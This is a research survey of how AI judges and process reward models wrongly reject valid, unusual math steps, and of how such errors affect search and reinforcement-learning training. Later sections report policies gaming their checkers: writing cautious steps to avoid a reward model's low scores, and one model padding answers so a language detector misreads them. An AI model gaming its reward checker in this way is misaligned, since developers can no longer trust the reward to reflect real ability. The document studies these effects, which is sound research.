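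The ratio is stricter on easier questions. Suppose the completer solves 60% of attempts from the beginning but only 20% after an unusual valid step. Eight rollouts would usually include a success, so the ordinary hard label would probably be "right". But the ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.33, so Sun and colleagues' rule marks the step wrong. Ding and colleagues use the same ratio to adjust soft labels just before a suspected error. They train only on questions that the completer solves often, so a new method on a hard question would get no label from them.

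### Scoring progress under a separate prover

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) scores a step by how much it changes a model's chance of reaching the right answer, not by whether the step is valid. The model that attempts to finish the solution, called the prover, is different from the policy that wrote the step. If the prover succeeds 30% of the time before a step and 50% after it, the step scores +0.20.

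The change of definition matters most for a step that the prover can't continue. The cases below use the same success rates to compute both a hard label from eight rollouts and progress.

| Success rate before the step | Success rate after it | Chance of the hard label "wrong" | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 66% | +0.04 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 66% | −0.55 |

If the prover can't solve the problem with or without the step, a new method scores zero, whereas the hard label would have marked it wrong. If the step helps even slightly, its score is positive. But the third case, in which the prover already has a method that works and the policy tries another, is as bad as before, because the prover's difficulty in following the new method counts against the step. An invalid step can also score well if it happens to help the prover.

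Setlur and colleagues add the progress score, multiplied by a constant, to the policy's own chance of reaching the right answer after the step. Including the policy's chance can protect a new method that the policy can finish. Suppose the policy in the third case succeeds 70% of the time after the unusual step. With a constant of 1, the total is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15, which is still positive, but a conventional step that leaves both models' success rates unchanged might score 0.70. The prover's success rate rises again once the new method reaches a point from which the prover can finish, but the credit goes to the later step that reaches this point instead of the step that introduced the method.

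The strongest model isn't always the best prover. A very weak prover fails whether it starts before or after almost any step, and a very strong one succeeds from either point, so both give scores near zero. One way to adjust the prover's strength is to let the policy make K attempts and count a success if any of them is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability Q, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K.

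This applies the earlier formula for rollouts to a different purpose. A step that raises Q from 0.01 to 0.05 makes progress of 0.04 when K = 1, 0.15 when K = 4 and 0.53 when K = 32. A large K therefore makes small gains easier to detect on hard problems but harder to detect on easy ones, where the prover's success rate is close to 1 both before and after the step. In searches with a small Gemma model, Setlur and colleagues got better results with K = 4 than with K = 2 or K = 32. No value of K helps with a method that the policy never manages to finish, because the formula gives zero whenever Q is zero.

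A prover can also be a separate model, and a weaker model may be good enough. In searches with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, the 9-billion model was a better prover for the 27-billion policy than the 27-billion model itself. Setlur and colleagues' analysis requires a prover to distinguish between the policy's steps and to rank them in roughly the same order as the policy's own chances of success after each step. A prover that can't follow a method the policy has mastered fails the second condition on steps that use that method. In their training experiments, the provers stayed fixed and the policy soon overtook them. Average accuracy kept improving, but a fixed prover cannot learn to continue a method that the policy discovers later. Setlur and colleagues expect updating the prover during training to help, but they did not test this.

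## How often AI judges reject correct and unusual solutions

An AI judge reads the steps of a solution and gives a verdict without having to finish the solution itself, so it could approve a method that no completer model can continue. Some judges are general language models prompted to look for errors, and others are process reward models whose low scores count as rejections. Researchers have often measured how much correct work these judges reject, but have seldom recorded whether the rejected work was unusual.

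### Correct solutions of rising difficulty

ProcessBench is a collection of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first error, if there was one. Many of the solutions have no errors, and a judge passes one of these only if it finds no fault in any step. Xie and colleagues report that GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model and one of the older judges they list, passed 91% of the correct solutions to grade-school problems, 77% on high-school competition problems, and 58% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. The pass rate of another older judge, Alibaba's process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, fell less, from 96% on the grade-school problems to 86% on OlympiadBench.

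Based on these figures, GPT-4o rejected at most 42% of correct OlympiadBench solutions for using an unfamiliar technique, and the reward model at most 14%. The true shares are probably much smaller, because harder problems differ in other ways too. Their solutions tend to be longer, and each extra step gives the judge another chance to wrongly flag an error.

The wording of the question also affects how often judges reject correct proofs. ProcessBench asks a language model to name the first wrong step, or to answer −1 if there is none. *Hard2Verify* compared this question with a request for a separate verdict on every step, using the same competition-level proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 81% of the fully correct proofs when it judged each step, but only 52% when it was asked for the first wrong one. Asking for the first error may lead the model to assume that there is one.

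Kong and colleagues report figures for more recent judges on their 888 expert-graded proofs, which range from undergraduate exercises to doctoral qualifying exams. The last column of the table covers a subset of 91 doctoral-level proofs.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid doctoral-level proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 27% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 35% | 61% |
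| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 29% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 51% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 62% | 96% |

GPT-5.5 rejected nearly half of the valid doctoral-level proofs, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected almost none, so harder mathematics doesn't by itself cause more false rejections. A lack of ability doesn't seem to explain GPT-5.5's rejections either, since it was the best of the eleven models at writing proofs for the same problems. Across the models, the better provers tended to accept fewer valid proofs (a rank correlation of −0.49), and they also caught more of the invalid ones.

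### What strict judges object to

Kong and colleagues sort false rejections into two types. The first is the over-strictness mentioned earlier, which accounts for nearly all of GPT-5.5's false rejections. In their example, a proof that a system returns to rest after a small disturbance uses the standard method of replacing the equations near the resting point with simpler linear ones. The judge rejects the proof because it omits the routine derivation.

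The second type is a mismatch of interpretation, where the judge relies on one formulation and rejects an equivalent one. Kong and colleagues' example concerns the Borel sets of the real line, which are all the sets one can build from open intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Closed intervals produce the same sets. For example, the open interval from 0 to 1 is the union of the closed intervals from 1/n to 1 − 1/n for n = 2, 3, 4, .... A judge that relies on the open-interval definition may reject a valid proof that starts from closed intervals. GPT-5.5 made no mistakes of this type. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much more lenient model, rejected 17 valid proofs, 12 through over-strictness and 5 through a mismatch of interpretation.

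The mismatch is closer to a rejection of an unfamiliar method, but closed intervals are hardly new. The test was also unlikely to show many such rejections. Kong and colleagues warned the models that wrote proofs that using any result too advanced for school or early university courses would earn a zero, and they told the judges to accept a different method if it was valid. Without these two instructions, judges might reject unusual methods more often.

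Counting rejected proofs also misses valid steps that a judge rejects inside a flawed proof. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but its score on them fell to 55 when a second model also graded whether GPT-5.5's objections matched the experts'. The drop reflects both overlooked errors and misplaced objections, so it doesn't give a false rejection rate for steps. But if developers used such objections to label steps, the misplaced ones would penalize valid steps even though the verdict on the proof was right.

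### Valid but roundabout algebra

*Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) is the most direct test of whether judges reject unusual work. It uses solutions written by a program to simple equations of the form ax + b = cx + d, with whole-number coefficients from −10 to 10. Some solutions follow the usual route. For 4x + 7 = 2x − 5, the lines are 2x + 7 = −5, then 2x = −12, then x = −6. Others take one of six kinds of valid detour, which the table illustrates on the same equation.

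| Detour | Possible next line |
|---|---|
| Add the same term to both sides | 4x + 10 = 2x − 2 |
| Move terms to the right-hand side | 7 = −2x − 5 |
| Multiply by a nonzero constant | 8x + 14 = 4x − 10 |
| Divide by a nonzero constant | 2x + 3.5 = x − 2.5 |
| Multiply by an expression containing x | 4x² + 7x = 2x² − 5x |
| Square both sides | (4x + 7)² = (2x − 5)² |

The first four detours leave the equation's solutions unchanged. The last two can add false candidates, here 0 and −1/3, so Mazdarani and Toxtli counted a written solution that used either one as valid only if it included substituting every candidate into the original equation. The same reasoning applied to the earlier example of multiplying 2x + 3 = 7 by x. An exact checking program confirmed which written solutions were valid.

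The program also wrote invalid solutions. Half had an arithmetic or algebraic error that led to a wrong answer, and the other half had an invalid step but still gave the correct answer in the last line. For each solution, the judge had to state whether the final answer was right, whether the whole derivation was valid, and which step, if any, was the first wrong one.

Mazdarani and Toxtli tested three openly available models with 14 to 20 billion parameters. Each judged 1,080 standard solutions and 1,080 roundabout ones, and a third of each set was valid. The table shows how often each model called the derivation valid, averaging the two kinds of invalid solution.

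| Judge | Standard, valid | Standard, invalid | Roundabout, valid | Roundabout, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 98% | 2% | 24% | 28% |
| Qwen3-14B | 94% | 17% | 16% | 29% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 92% | 2% | 15% | 12% |

The AI judges rejected between 2% and 8% of valid standard solutions, but 76%, 84% and 85% of valid roundabout ones. Their verdicts on roundabout solutions also barely distinguished valid derivations from invalid ones. The judges approved valid standard solutions 77 to 97 percentage points more often than invalid ones, depending on the model. For roundabout solutions, the difference was about 3 points with Phi-4-Reasoning, and GPT-OSS and Qwen3 approved invalid derivations more often than valid ones.

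GPT-OSS rejected 272 of the 360 valid roundabout solutions, too many to be explained only by caution about multiplying by x and squaring, which produce false answers when used carelessly. Mazdarani and Toxtli leave a breakdown by kind of detour to future work, but if each kind supplied 60 solutions, those two account for at most 120 rejections. The model must then have rejected at least 152 of the other 240, or 63%, although their detours were no riskier than doubling both sides.

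The models often rejected the derivation while accepting its result. Qwen3 judged the final answer correct for 90% of the valid roundabout solutions and the derivation invalid for 84%, so it did both for at least 74%. Phi-4-Reasoning misjudged the final answer more often than Qwen3, for 44% of these solutions, even though the answer can be checked by substituting one number into the original equation.

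Some apparent rejections may have been unreadable replies, because Mazdarani and Toxtli counted badly formatted replies as wrong. This can't have mattered much for Qwen3. An unreadable reply would normally have been marked wrong on the final answer too, and Qwen3 was marked wrong on the final answer for only 10% of these solutions.

Skipped work is harder to rule out as a reason for the rejections. In the roundabout example that Mazdarani and Toxtli print, the solution goes from 8x + 14 = 4x − 10 to 4x = −24, moving two terms at once, while the standard version moves one term per line. If many of the roundabout solutions skip lines like this, the judges may have rejected them partly for the missing lines. A fairer comparison would include standard solutions that skip as much work.

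The result also depends on which of the judge's answers counts as the verdict. In a second run, Mazdarani and Toxtli sampled seven replies for each solution and took a majority vote on each question. GPT-OSS then called 81% of the valid roundabout derivations invalid, but for 96% its answer to the third question was that no step was wrong, which would make its false rejection rate only 4%. The lower rate doesn't show better judgment, because in over 90% of the invalid roundabout solutions the vote also either found no wrong step or misidentified it.

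Further training greatly changed the verdicts. Mazdarani and Toxtli trained the models on 4,000 solutions with correct labels and explanations that a stronger model had polished. Phi-4-Reasoning then accepted 94% of the valid roundabout derivations and under 2% of the invalid ones, so a model of that size can learn to tell them apart. Qwen3 accepted 86% of the valid ones but also 80% of the invalid ones, which suggests that it had mainly become more lenient. The training examples contained the same six detours as the test, so the gains don't show that even Phi-4-Reasoning would accept valid derivations with other detours.

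The test shows that a judge can be accurate on ordinary solutions and nearly useless on valid variations of them. These equations are very different from a new proof technique, though, and Mazdarani and Toxtli don't claim that the results extend to proofs. Larger models may also have no trouble with the equations. Doubling both sides is a familiar operation that serves no purpose here, while a mathematician adopts a new method because it achieves something.

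### Traces of the problem in other tests

Other studies mention unusual solutions only in passing. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 small judges on eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The judges saw the correct answer and, for mathematics, a worked solution. After analysing the three best judges, they report that a judge "occasionally" rejects correct solutions to competition mathematics problems when the solutions use uncommon notation or non-standard derivations.

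Laddha and colleagues don't report how often judges rejected correct, unusual solutions, but their accuracy figures limit how often this could have happened. The best judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right about 92% of the competition solutions, so false rejections of all kinds made up less than 8% of its verdicts there. The researchers also counted any solution with a correct final answer as correct, so some of the rejected derivations may have been faulty. But they told the judges to consider only the final answer, so a derivation's non-standard form should not have led to a rejection.

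In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 435 proofs by language models on the 0 to 7 scale used in mathematics olympiads. The best automatic grader combined five readings by OpenAI's o3 with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Ma and colleagues then inspected 50 proofs on which at least two of the five readings differed from the expert's mark by at least two points. Marks that were too low (12.2%) were about as common as marks that were too high (10.8%).

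The grader usually gave these low marks because it penalized an early slip in an otherwise correct proof, subtracted points twice for one flaw, or required justification for very small steps. Ma and colleagues don't list unfamiliar methods among the causes. Requiring justification for such small steps resembles the over-strictness that Kong and colleagues found, and could affect both new and textbook methods.

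Another of their experiments compared two sets of grading instructions. One let the grader give equivalent credit for a valid alternative approach, while the stricter set told it to penalize any departure from the marking scheme. With the strict instructions, o3's average mark fell by 0.3 points, from almost exactly the experts' average to below it. Every proof could have lost 0.3 points, or one proof in ten could have taken another route and lost three of its seven points while the rest lost none; the average doesn't show which happened. For the two weaker graders tested, the strict instructions brought marks closer to the experts' because they offset a tendency to give too much credit.

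### Judges that accept nearly everything

Much evidence suggests that AI judges are more often too lenient than too strict. *Hard2Verify* tested 29 judges on the steps of proofs written by leading models of 2025. Some of the results follow.

| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Correct proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% | 86% | 6% |
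| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% | 81% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 56% | 98% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% | 98% | 80% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 90% | 98% | 84% |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 93% | 87% | 67% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 87% | 72% | 44% | 18% |

Weak judges approved nearly every step, right or wrong. One proof showed that two polynomials are equal at a single point and concluded that their coefficients match. The judge Seed-OSS-36B accepted this step, although the conclusion is false in general. For example, x² and x are both 1 at x = 1, but their coefficients differ. A judge like this would seldom penalize a new method because it would seldom penalize anything.

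The step figures exaggerate the leniency somewhat, because the annotators marked a sound step as wrong if it depended on an earlier error. A judge that approved such a step on its own logic was therefore counted as accepting a wrong one. The figures for whole proofs avoid this problem, and Llama-3.3-70B still passed 84% of the flawed proofs. Two studies from 2026 also found leniency. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% of the invalid proofs in Kong and colleagues' set, and Laddha and colleagues attribute 60% to 65% of their best judges' errors to accepting wrong answers.

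The two process reward models at the bottom of the table were too lenient with steps but often too harsh with proofs. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 72% of the wrong steps, yet it passed only 44% of the fully correct proofs. A single rejected step is enough to fail a proof, and six correct steps, each with an 87% chance of approval, all pass only 43% of the time. (The percentages for the reward models fit a sample of just 18 correct proofs, of which Qwen's passed 8, so they are rough.)

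### How a lenient judge can reject a rare technique

A judge that is far too lenient overall can still reject almost every use of a particular valid technique, and its overall error rate wouldn't show this. Llama-3.3-70B rejected only 17 of the 1,080 correct steps in *Hard2Verify*, but those 17 could include every use of some rare technique. Nobody has reported what those steps had in common.

A judge would reject correct but unusual steps if it scored steps by how closely they resemble correct steps from its training. Suppose familiar valid steps score 0.9, common errors that look like familiar steps score 0.6, and valid steps that use a rare technique score 0.4. With a cutoff of 0.5, the judge accepts the errors and rejects the rare technique. Raising the cutoff to 0.7 rejects both, and lowering it to 0.3 accepts both. No cutoff accepts the rare technique and rejects the errors, because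 the judge scores the errors higher.

Qwen3-14B behaved much like this on the roundabout equations, rejecting 84% of the valid derivations and accepting 29% of the invalid ones. Ma and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in o3. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, o3 scored poor proofs 1.7 points higher and good proofs 0.8 points lower than it did with these aids, because it was worse at telling good proofs from poor ones.

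Judges may also accept correct steps more often when the steps resemble their own writing. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own proofs but only 85% of those in GPT-5's, so it wrongly rejected GPT-5's steps about twice as often. The method and style of its own steps are presumably more familiar to it. But the two models' proofs also differ in length and detail, and GPT-5's verdicts varied much less depending on which model wrote the proof.

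### The comparison that is missing

These studies show that AI judges reject some correct work and that, in one simple setting, small models reject valid detours most of the time. None of them had mathematicians rate correct solutions for novelty and compared how often judges rejected the usual and unusual ones. In such a test, the raters would need to work without seeing the judges' verdicts, and the two groups would need to match in difficulty, length and amount of explanation, since each of these can cause rejections by itself. The test would also need invalid solutions that use unusual techniques, because otherwise a judge that approves everything would get a perfect score.

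Testing whether AI judges reject novel proofs more often than ordinary ones requires a modest number of correct proofs, but more than existing datasets contain. If a judge rejects 10% of ordinary correct proofs and 20% of novel ones, detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 200 correct proofs of each kind. *Hard2Verify*, which took more than 500 hours of expert work, contains 42 correct proofs in total.

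## What rejected steps do to search and training

A checker's mistaken verdict does harm only when it is used to choose a solution, guide a search or train a model. Both calculations and experiments are available for the effects on search. For training, predictions about unfamiliar methods come only from calculations, because experiments so far have studied other kinds of false rejection.

### Choosing among finished solutions

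Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that false acceptances matter far more than false rejections, because false acceptances cap accuracy while false rejections only slow the search. They had already made this claim in *OC-PRM*, an earlier version of the work. In their setup, a policy samples N solutions to a problem, a checker accepts or rejects each one, and the system returns one of the accepted solutions. If the checker makes some false acceptances but no false rejections, accuracy levels off below 100% as N grows. If it makes no false acceptances, accuracy approaches 100% even if it rejects most valid solutions.

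To illustrate the second result, suppose 30% of the samples are correct and the checker never accepts a wrong one. If it accepts every correct solution, nine samples give at least a 95% chance of one acceptance. If it rejects 90% of the correct solutions, 99 samples are needed for the same chance. Every accepted solution is still correct, so the rejections only increase the amount of sampling needed.

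But each half of the theorem sets the other error rate to zero, and real checkers make both kinds of error. Let s be the share of samples that are correct, a the false acceptance rate and b the false rejection rate. For large N, accuracy tends to

s(1 − b) / (s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a)

The top of the fraction is the share of samples that are correct and accepted, and the bottom is the share accepted in total. Agrawal and colleagues derive the same ratio on the way to their proof. With s = 0.3, it gives these limits:

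| False rejection rate (b) | Accuracy if a = 0 | Accuracy if a = 0.01 | Accuracy if a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 96% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 81% | 30% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 0% |

The theorem applies to the top row and the first column. In the other cells, false rejections also lower the cap, because they leave fewer correct solutions among the same number of wrong ones. At a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the checker accepts a tenth of both the correct and the wrong solutions, so its choice is no better than a random pick.

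In the bottom row, only an unfamiliar method solves the problem, and the checker always rejects that method. If the checker also rejects every wrong solution, the system has to pick at random and is right 30% of the time. If it accepts a tenth of the wrong solutions, accuracy falls from 30% with one sample to 16% with ten and about 0.02% with a hundred, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the checker accepts.

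The theorem also assumes that the checker is equally likely to reject any correct solution. Suppose a checker with a = 0 rejects half of the valid solutions to every problem. With enough samples, it gets every problem right. A second checker accepts all valid solutions to half of the problems and rejects all valid solutions to the others. It has the same average false rejection rate, but its accuracy never rises above 65%.

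### Dropping unfinished solutions

A search that scores unfinished solutions gives the checker more opportunities to reject a valid one. If the checker accepts each valid step with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a valid ten-step solution passes only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). When the rejections are random, this is manageable, since seven valid attempts give a 95% chance that at least one passes.

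A checker is much less likely to accept a solution that uses an unfamiliar method. Suppose the solution needs three unusual steps, each accepted 30% of the time, and seven ordinary ones, each accepted 95% of the time. The checker then accepts the whole solution about 2% of the time, compared with 60% for a solution with ten ordinary steps. If it always rejects one of the unusual steps, it will never accept the solution, however many attempts are made.

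Many searches rank the candidates and keep the best few, so an unusual step with a low score can stay in if the other candidates score even lower. Once the search drops an unfinished solution, it never reaches the final answer that might have shown the step to be sound. AlphaGo's search could return to a move it had first rated poorly, but a search that keeps only the top few candidates cannot return to one it has dropped.

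### PRISM and the steps that come too early

Agrawal and colleagues based a training method, PRISM, on their argument about false acceptances. PRISM trains a process reward model on pairs of next steps, one good and one bad, that follow the same opening, so that the model learns to score the good step higher.

The human labels in PRM800K yielded about 26,000 pairs. Agrawal and colleagues raised the total to about 220,000 by using later steps from the same solution as bad next steps. They acknowledge that such a step may be correct, for example when it gives the root of a quadratic equation before the simplifications that lead to it, but they still consider it a bad continuation because it comes too early.

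This practice labels some valid steps as bad. A solution to 2x + 3 = 7 might continue with 2x = 4 and then x = 2. A pair made from it would teach the model to score x = 2 below 2x = 4 as the next line, although x = 2 also follows from the equation. Skipping steps in a long proof can leave a gap. But the pairs don't distinguish jumps that a reader could easily fill in from jumps that need an argument, and a new method that reaches in one line what usually takes five would resemble the bad examples.

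On PRMBench, a test set for process reward models, PRISM training cut the false acceptance rate for steps from 69% to 47% but raised the false rejection rate from 4.3% to 12.7%. Similar training on 12,000 pairs without the added early-step examples gave a false acceptance rate of 61% and a false rejection rate of 7.2%, so most of the increase in false rejections came with those examples.

The trade was good on average. When a system chooses between valid and invalid steps, the checker helps in proportion to (1 − b)/a, which rose from 1.4 to 1.9. But false acceptances fell to 68% of their old level, so a particular technique benefits only if the checker still accepts at least 68% as many of its valid uses as before. If acceptance of a rare technique dropped from 60% to 40%, the technique would fare slightly worse against invalid steps than under the more lenient model.

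The cost was larger on hard problems. After three rounds of PRISM training, the share of fully correct ProcessBench solutions that the model passed fell from 96% to 94% on grade-school problems, but from 86% to 73% on olympiad problems. The share of flawed olympiad solutions in which it found the first error rose only from 55% to 59%. (The column headings in these results are confusing, but the original model's figures match the pass rates that Xie and colleagues report for it.)

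PRISM also leaves out pairs where the model already scores the bad step above the good one, because Agrawal and colleagues consider them too difficult to learn from reliably. If the model scores a valid but unfamiliar step too low, PRISM is therefore likely to leave out the pairs that could correct the error.

Even so, systems solved more mathematics and coding problems with PRISM scores than with the original model's scores, both in step-by-step search and in choosing among finished solutions. This supports the view that false acceptances are the bigger problem on ordinary test sets. The results don't separate common methods from rare ones.

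The rule in these experiments was also more forgiving than the one in the theorem. The system grouped solutions by final answer, added up the scores in each group, and returned the answer with the highest total. Suppose 30 of 100 solutions reach the right answer by an unfamiliar method and score only 0.3 each, for a total of 9. If wrong solutions score 0.9 each, more than ten of them must give the same answer to win. If there are only three correct solutions instead of 30, two wrong ones with the same answer are enough. Voting therefore protects an unfamiliar method only if the policy already uses it often.

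### What the training formula predicts

In training, the checker's verdicts change how often the policy uses a method. Developers often reward accepted solutions and subtract a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Under the best policy for this objective, each option's probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(reward/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and a small λ lets the policy follow the rewards closely. Agrawal and colleagues use this formula to explain why high scores for wrong steps are dangerous.

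The same formula shows what happens to a valid method that the checker often rejects. Suppose the policy uses a familiar method 90% of the time and a new one 10% of the time, and both always give correct solutions. The checker accepts the familiar method 95% of the time and the new one 30% of the time, and each acceptance earns a reward of 1. The average rewards are 0.95 and 0.30, so training multiplies the odds of the new method by exp(−0.65/λ). With λ = 0.1, the odds fall from 1:9 to about 1:6,000. With λ = 1, they fall only to about 1:17, a probability of 5.5%.

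This calculation treats each method as a single option with an average reward. The odds of the new method fall less if the checker's verdict depends on how the policy writes the solution. Suppose 30% of the ways of writing up the new method always pass and the rest always fail. The policy can then shift towards the versions that pass, and with λ = 0.1 the method's odds fall only to about 1:28. If the checker rejects every version, they fall to about 1:190,000.

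A low acceptance rate hurts a method only when the alternatives have higher rates. If the familiar method gives wrong solutions to a problem and the checker accepts 5% of them, the new method's 30% is the higher rate, and the formula with λ = 0.1 raises the new method's odds from 1:9 to about 1.4:1. But a policy doesn't learn each problem separately. If both methods work on most training problems, the policy may learn from those problems to abandon the new method, even on the few where only the new method works.

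The formula gives the end point of training. Many developers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several solutions to a problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If the checker accepts three familiar solutions (reward 1) and rejects a new one (reward 0), the average is 0.75. The accepted solutions are 0.25 above it and the rejected one is 0.75 below, so the policy becomes less likely to write the new one. If the checker rejects all four, every reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing from the problem. If it accepts one wrong solution and rejects three correct new ones, the policy becomes more likely to repeat the mistake.

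A method that has become rare is also hard to recover. At odds of 1:6,000, a training run that samples 256 solutions per update would produce the method about once every 23 updates. Even if the developers then installed a perfect checker, it would have few examples of the method to reward.

### Why a correction for noisy verdicts doesn't help

If developers know a checker's error rates, they can try to correct for them. A checker accepts correct solutions with probability 1 − b and wrong ones with probability a. Write the verdict as 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and replace it with

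(verdict − a) / (1 − a − b)

The corrected reward averages 1 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, as it would with a perfect checker. Gupta and Joshi describe a correction of this type, which needs both error rates, and another that needs only the false rejection rate. Both corrections assume that the chance of a checker error depends only on whether the solution is correct.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) shows how badly that assumption can fail for programs that compare a final answer with a key. Xin rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop, so any rejection was an error. The study collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. One checker rejected 4.8% of the equivalent answers overall, but 35% of those in the square-root category and 25% of those involving fractions and decimals.

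If this checker never accepts a wrong answer, correcting with the overall rate divides every reward by 0.952. Correct answers then receive an average reward of 0.68 (0.649/0.952) in the square-root category and slightly more than 1 in categories with few rejections. The correction raises both averages without closing the gap between them.

The outcome is worse for a technique that the checker always rejects. If a and b are both 0.05 overall, every valid use of the technique gets a corrected reward of −0.05/0.90, or about −0.06, while wrong solutions average zero. Using the technique's own false rejection rate wouldn't solve this, because a checker that rejects every use, valid or not, gives no information about which uses are valid.

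Tests of the corrections have had mixed results. In one experiment by Gupta and Joshi, false rejections depended on the answer's format, and a correction raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2, so the approach can work even when errors are unevenly spread. It estimated the error rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a second checker. In another experiment, the answer key contained wrong answers that the model itself tended to give, and the same type of correction failed even with the true error rates. Neither experiment involved a rejected method of reasoning.

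### What training experiments have found

Egashira and colleagues trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an accurate checker, the models improved from about 20% correct to 90%. When the checker rejected every correct answer containing a common formatting symbol, the models first stopped using the symbol, then learned the arithmetic and reached a similar accuracy.

In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, and at first almost all the correct answers were in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while an OLMo model kept using English but added repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify it. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

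These results support the claim that false rejections only cause delay, but accuracy recovered because the models could express the same arithmetic in another way. The rejected form largely disappeared. If a checker rejected a mathematical method instead, accuracy could recover in the same way on problems that a conventional method also solves, and the accuracy curve would not show that the policy had lost the method. Egashira and colleagues expect no such recovery on problems with no accepted alternative. They argue, but have not tested, that training can at best reach a plateau in a domain where the checker rejects everything.

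False rejections may also be most common on the hardest problems, where a search is likely to have the fewest correct alternatives. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that worked without reference solutions and rejected 49% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

Other studies in their survey found lasting harm. A policy trained with an ordinary rule-based answer checker ended at 51.8% accuracy, compared with 54.5% when a small model corrected the checker's false rejections. Another study compared the effects of random checking errors during training on programming tasks. The final score was 20.8 with no errors, 16.0 with mostly false rejections, and 14.6 with mostly false acceptances. In both cases with errors, correct solutions were more likely than incorrect ones to be approved, by the same margin. False acceptances did more damage,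 as Agrawal and colleagues would predict, but mostly false rejections still caused a drop of 4.8 points, compared with 6.2.

### Policies that learn to be cautious

All of these experiments used verdicts on whole answers. When step scores are part of the reward, a policy can also increase its reward by writing steps that the checker is unlikely to give a low score.

*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) tested two rewards based on step scores, using mathematics problems with images. One added the average step score to the outcome reward, and the other rewarded each step separately. Both gave lower test accuracy than the outcome reward alone, and the policy's solutions became shorter, with fewer steps. The paper attributes this partly to the process reward model's training labels. In solutions with wrong answers, the steps after the first error rarely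 lead to a correct answer, so the model had learned to give late steps low scores.

The paper describes the resulting solutions as "conservative analyses and concise responses" that avoid the process reward model's scrutiny. In one example, the policy restates the facts of an angle problem in three safe steps, then makes one wrong calculation. If the safe steps score 0.95 each and the last one 0.10, the average is still 0.74. Multiplying the scores would give 0.09, which would discourage this solution more strongly, but it would also discourage any valid solution with one falsely rejected step.

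The same paper also tested giving step scores a smaller role. It reduced the reward for a solution with the right answer if its step scores fell sharply. The policy averaged 58.2% across six test sets when the penalty was half the reward, and 56.3% when it was the whole reward. With the larger penalty, a correct solution with a single sharp drop in its step scores earned no more than a wrong one.

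*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also compared outcome rewards with a mixture of outcome rewards and average step scores. The last two columns of the table give the share of problems from two competitions that each policy solved at least once in 128 attempts.

| Policy | Average accuracy, outcome only | Average accuracy, mixture | Solved in 128 attempts, outcome only | Solved in 128 attempts, mixture |
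|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 49.9% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 53.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | 68.1% | 65.3% |

The mixture lowered average accuracy for all three policies. The figures for 128 attempts better indicate whether a policy has lost rare methods, because a policy that has lost one may fail on some problems however often it tries. These figures fell for two of the three policies, but only by the equivalent of about two problems out of 60, which is weak evidence of lost methods.

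Step scores don't always make solutions shorter. When Liu and colleagues rewarded everything before the first error in a wrong solution, the policy divided its work into many more steps. In both studies, the policy adapted to what was rewarded. Gupta and Joshi cite another case, in which rephrasing a policy's solutions removed 43% of the reward it had gained from a process reward model. Neither study of step scores counted the methods the policies used, so it remains an inference that policies that avoid doubtful steps also avoid unfamiliar ones.

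PRISM's results in training are harder to interpret than its results in search. A small Qwen policy reached 42.5% on grade-school problems when PRISM supplied the reward, compared with 31.16% when the original process reward model did. On olympiad problems, the policy trained with PRISM did slightly worse, at 4.0% against 5.0%. In a study that shares two authors with PRISM, Gupta and Joshi report a collapse from 71.11% to the same 31.16%. If the two 31.16% figures come from the same run, training on either model's scores made the policy worse, though PRISM's scores did less damage.

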